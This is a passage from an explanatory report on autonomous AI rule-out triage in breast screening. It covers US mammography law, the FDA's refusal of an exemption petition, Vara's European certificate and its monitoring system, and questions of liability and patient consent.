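Leaving AI-negative mammograms unread in the United States would take more than a new device authorisation, because the Mammography Quality Standards Act and its regulations also control who may interpret a mammogram. The regulations, in eCFR's *Quality standards*, require an interpreting physician to have a state licence, 60 hours of education in mammography, and either board certification or three months of formal training. Most must also have read at least 240 examinations under supervision in the six months before they qualify.

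The facility has to write a report for each examination, with the name of the physician who interpreted it, an overall assessment such as "negative" or "benign", and a category for breast density. The American College of Radiology, the main professional body for American radiologists, tells facilities that the interpreting physician signs the report. Software could supply the assessment and the density category, but a facility that left a mammogram unread would have no interpreting physician to name. A radiologist who signed AI-negative reports without opening the images would be making a false statement in each one.

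A clinic probably can't get around this by using software it already has. The same regulations require every device used in mammography to have met the FDA's premarket requirements for its type "with that intended use". Software the FDA cleared as a reading aid doesn't meet that condition when a clinic uses it to replace the reader.

The FDA can amend its own regulations, but the Mammography Quality Standards Act directs the agency to require interpretation by a qualified physician. Congress would therefore probably have to change the law before clinics could leave mammograms unread. It might also have to consider who is responsible for the result. The Act requires the facility that takes a mammogram to ensure that the interpretation meets the quality standards, even if it is done elsewhere.

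Triage would also make it harder for some radiologists to stay qualified, which requires reading at least 960 mammograms every 24 months. If triage ruled out 61 per cent of mammograms, the Baltimore share, a radiologist who reads only screening mammograms would need a caseload of about 2,480 in two years to have 960 left to read. Those with smaller caseloads would lose their qualification or have to make up the number, for example by reading examinations alongside colleagues, which the rule also counts. The extra reading would take some of the time that triage saved.

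### Why the FDA kept its review

In October 2025, the radiology AI developer Harrison.ai asked the FDA to stop reviewing some products before sale if their makers already had clearance for a similar product. The FDA's notice of the petition listed four types of software, covering detection, diagnosis, image analysis and triage. None of them would leave a mammogram unread by a radiologist, so the exemption would not have allowed rule-out triage. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, and its reasons are still relevant to rule-out triage.

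The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA disagreed because, in screening mammography, imaging alone often cannot settle whether a woman has cancer, so a physician can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Whether the software was right may not be known until after it has contributed to a misdiagnosis.

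This argument is even stronger for an unread mammogram, because nobody orders further tests after a normal result. Rule-out triage also removes the radiologist the petition relied on to notice the fault.

The FDA also doubted that one clearance shows a company can be trusted with its next product. It looked at all the clearance applications under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis over several years. It had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had an authorised product. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency also cited the limits of monitoring products after sale.

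The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. A company describes future updates and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan in advance. These plans could suit rule-out software, since the Transpara update in Norway changed which examinations fell below a fixed cut-off. But the plan would have to cover recalibrating the cut-off as well as updating the model.

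In its comments on the petition, the American College of Radiology (2026) set out conditions in case the FDA granted the exemption, and did not ask for outright refusal. It said companies should sell exempted products only to sites whose users can interpret the images without the software, publish a summary of each product's performance, and take part in an independent national registry that compares results between clinics. The first condition could not be applied to ruled-out examinations, because nobody interprets them.

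The College also explained that the FDA's existing database of reported problems would miss many errors because it depends on complaints. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes a correct report and moves on without telling anyone. With rule-out triage, no radiologist would read the AI-negative mammogram and disagree, so the complaint would have to come from a woman whose cancer appeared later.

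Some of the College's members feared that responsibility for checking software would move from companies and the regulator to clinics, which are not paid for the work. Large hospitals may be able to test products themselves, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would let entirely new products into clinics without review.

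The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had already opposed autonomous software in 2020, when their leaders wrote to the FDA that AI as safe as the physicians it would replace was "a long way off" (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). The evidence has grown a great deal since then. In 2026 the ACR's council approved its first practice standard for imaging AI (The Cancer Letter, *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*).

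### What the European certificate allows

A CE mark allows a company to sell a medical device in the European Union. For higher-risk devices, the company first needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the product against the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Vara announced on 2 September 2026 that it had received this certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. It puts the software in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

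According to Vara's announcement, its software may report an examination as normal without a radiologist reading it if the software classifies it as clearly normal, but at least one radiologist must read every other examination. The company says the certificate covers organised population screening, which excludes women who come to a clinic with symptoms. The Next Web notes that Vara has not named the notified body.

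As of March 2025, Vara's software was certified to help assess breast images, according to Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a catalogue entry based on the company's information. In October 2025, Vara received a certificate for use as an independent second reader. The table compares the two newer certificates with the reading aids and worklist tools described above.

| Software | Authorised role | Who reads a mammogram that the software rates as normal |
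|---|---|---|
| MammoSightAI, United States | Ordering the worklist | A radiologist |
| Transpara, United States and Europe | Reading aid | One or two radiologists, depending on the programme |
| Vara, Europe, October 2025 | Independent second reader | One radiologist |
| Vara, Europe, September 2026 | Rule-out triage | Nobody |

The phrase "at least one radiologist" matters because a double-reading programme might use both of Vara's certificates. If the software ruled out 57 per cent of examinations, as in PRAIM, and replaced the second reader for the rest, radiologists would do 4,300 readings for every 10,000 women instead of 20,000, a reduction of 78 per cent. The Córdoba trial and PRAIM's model of rule-out triage both kept two radiologists on the remaining examinations, so neither shows what would happen with one radiologist.

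Vara says PRAIM provided an important part of the evidence for the certificate. The Next Web objects that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, a different use from the one now certified. The objection is largely right, although PRAIM's count of cancers among examinations tagged as normal helps estimate how many cancers would go unread.

### Human oversight without a human reader

Vara credits the certificate more to its monitoring system, ATMON, than to its model. According to Vara, ATMON sets the cut-off for each site and monitors changes in the mammography machines, software faults, and shifts in daily performance figures, recall and cancer detection. If any of these leaves its permitted range, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

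Separate cut-offs and hardware monitoring would address the faults that the Swiss and British programmes encountered, where the same software scored images differently on different machines or after an upgrade. A sudden shift in scores would probably show up within days, but a gradual loss of accuracy would be much harder to see. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and finds about 120 cancers. If the software's rate of missed cancers tripled from the level in PRAIM's control group, the site would find about five fewer cancers a year. The yearly total varies by about 11 through chance alone, so monitoring cancer detection at that site would not reveal the drop.

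Reading a sample of the ruled-out examinations would be a more direct check, but it too requires a large sample. Vara does not mention such a check in its announcements or give the limits that trigger a return to full reading.

Switching off the software also requires enough radiologists to read every mammogram. A site that had ruled out 57 per cent of its examinations, and cut its staff to match, would suddenly have 2.3 times as many to read. If it couldn't find the radiologists, women would wait longer for results, or managers would feel pressure to switch the software back on. A programme would therefore have to keep some spare reading capacity, which would reduce its savings.

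The EU's AI Act, which treats AI in devices of this kind as high-risk, will also require human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, disregard its output in a particular case and stop it. Vara argues that ATMON meets this requirement by keeping a human "on the loop", meaning that people supervise the system instead of approving each result.

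That reading is plausible, since the Act doesn't require a person to confirm every output of a medical device. But a person can disregard a result in a particular case only if something draws attention to that case, and on a ruled-out examination nothing would unless the woman reported a symptom or someone noticed a poor image. A stricter regulator could ask for a way for staff to send any examination to a radiologist, which would be easy to add. The question isn't urgent, because the EU has postponed this duty for medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web.

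### National rules still decide

The certificate lets Vara sell the software for this use, but does not oblige any screening programme to adopt it. Vara says that any rollout follows national guidelines, and that some of its customers' guidelines do not yet permit rule-out triage. Vara also says its software runs in more than half of Germany's national screening programme. During PRAIM, Germany required two radiologists to read every examination, and a CE mark does not override such a rule.

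The European Commission advises against replacing two readers with one AI-supported reader, so a programme that follows its guidelines could hardly go from two readers to none. The new Italian guideline and Britain's EDITH trial both keep at least one reader for every mammogram.

Radiation-protection law may be another obstacle, because a mammogram is an X-ray. A 2013 EU directive makes a practitioner, usually a doctor, clinically responsible for every medical exposure to radiation, and this responsibility includes evaluating the result. British regulations require employers to ensure that a clinical evaluation of each exposure is recorded. A programme might argue that its lead radiologist meets these duties by approving the software, its cut-off and its monitoring. A stricter reading would require a qualified person to evaluate each woman's images. Programmes would need their national authority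 to decide which reading applies before they left any mammogram unread.

### Who would answer for a missed cancer

A woman whose mammogram the AI scored below the cut-off might find a lump 14 months later. If a radiologist had read the mammogram, the woman could ask whether a competent colleague would have seen the tumour. When no one has read it, there are three main candidates for liability.

- The **manufacturer** could be liable if the software was defective, for example because it scored images from one make of machine too low.
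- The **screening programme or clinic** could be liable if it used the software outside its authorised purpose, ignored a warning or skipped local testing.
- A **physician** could be liable for approving an unsuitable cut-off, neglecting quality control or signing a report on images that nobody had seen.

Whoever sets the cut-off takes on much of the legal risk. If a clinic picks its own cut-off to save more reading, the manufacturer can argue that the clinic chose to miss more cancers. With ATMON, Vara's system sets the cut-off and determines when a site must stop, which would weaken that defence. In the United States, each facility must have a lead interpreting physician with general responsibility for its quality assurance. That physician would be an obvious target for a lawsuit even if they never saw the mammogram.

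A revised EU product liability directive will make the law more favourable to injured patients. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. The injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not negligence. If the technology is too complex for them to realistically prove the defect or the link, a court can presume it if it is likely enough.

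Causation would often be the hardest part to prove. Of the 732 women with cancer in the lowest-scoring 70 per cent of the million Norwegian examinations, radiologists had recalled only 107, so triage would have changed nothing for the rest. A woman would therefore need experts to re-examine her images and say that a radiologist would probably have recalled her. The experts would already know that she had cancer, and this hindsight would favour her.

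Some of the 107 cases would be stronger than others. In the 12 that both radiologists had found suspicious, a court could easily conclude that almost any reader would have recalled the woman. In the 40 that depended on one cautious reader, a manufacturer could reasonably reply that half of all readers would have missed the same cancer.

Manufacturers may also argue that their software, on average, misses no more cancers than radiologists do. That matters for regulatory approval, but it is a weaker defence against a claim by a woman whose tumour was plainly visible, because courts usually consider what a competent reader would have done with her images. They would have to decide whether software should meet that standard on each mammogram or only on average. The American College of Radiology raised a related concern that a change in how the FDA regulates software could indirectly alter the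 standard of care that courts apply to physicians.

Rule-out triage would save more in reading fees to set against possible compensation under double reading than under single reading. In the Norwegian data, ruling out 70 per cent of examinations would save about 13,300 readings for each cancer lost, or roughly 410,000 Canadian dollars at the Ontario fee of about 31 dollars per reading. In Baltimore, where one radiologist reads each examination, ruling out the low-risk group would save only about 1,900 readings per lost cancer, or 58,000 dollars at the same fee. A clinic there would also save the cost of many unnecessary recalls, and not every woman with a lost cancer would sue. Still, a single large award could exceed the reading fees saved for several lost cancers, which gives American clinics a financial reason for caution even if the law changed.

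### What women would know

American rules do not require facilities to tell most women who read their mammogram. The summary that a facility sends each woman must include the facility's name and contact details and an assessment of her breast density. The interpreting physician's name has to appear only in the full report, which goes to her doctor, or to her if she has not named one. If Congress allowed rule-out triage without changing the summary, a woman could receive a normal result from software without knowing it.

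Some women, such as those in the Australian discussion groups who wanted a person to make every decision, would find an unread mammogram unacceptable. Trials offer little further guidance on consent, because neither Córdoba nor EDITH asked women to accept having no reader.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation lets people refuse a decision made entirely by computer if it affects them significantly, with exceptions that include explicit consent or a specific law with safeguards. The conditions are stricter for health data. A normal result that leaves a woman two years from her next screening arguably counts as such a decision. If so, a programme would need either her explicit consent or a law that allows it to report her mammogram by software alone.

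Programmes could let women choose a human reader and still keep most of the reduction in reading. If a fifth of women asked for one, a programme that could otherwise rule out 57 per cent of examinations would still rule out 45 per cent. Programmes would have to offer the choice before the examination, because a woman who learns afterwards that nobody read her mammogram can do little except ask for a late reading.

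The result letter could also remind women to see a doctor about any new lump, even soon after a normal result. That advice applies to every screened woman, but it matters more after an unread mammogram, because a symptom may be the first reason anyone looks at the images.
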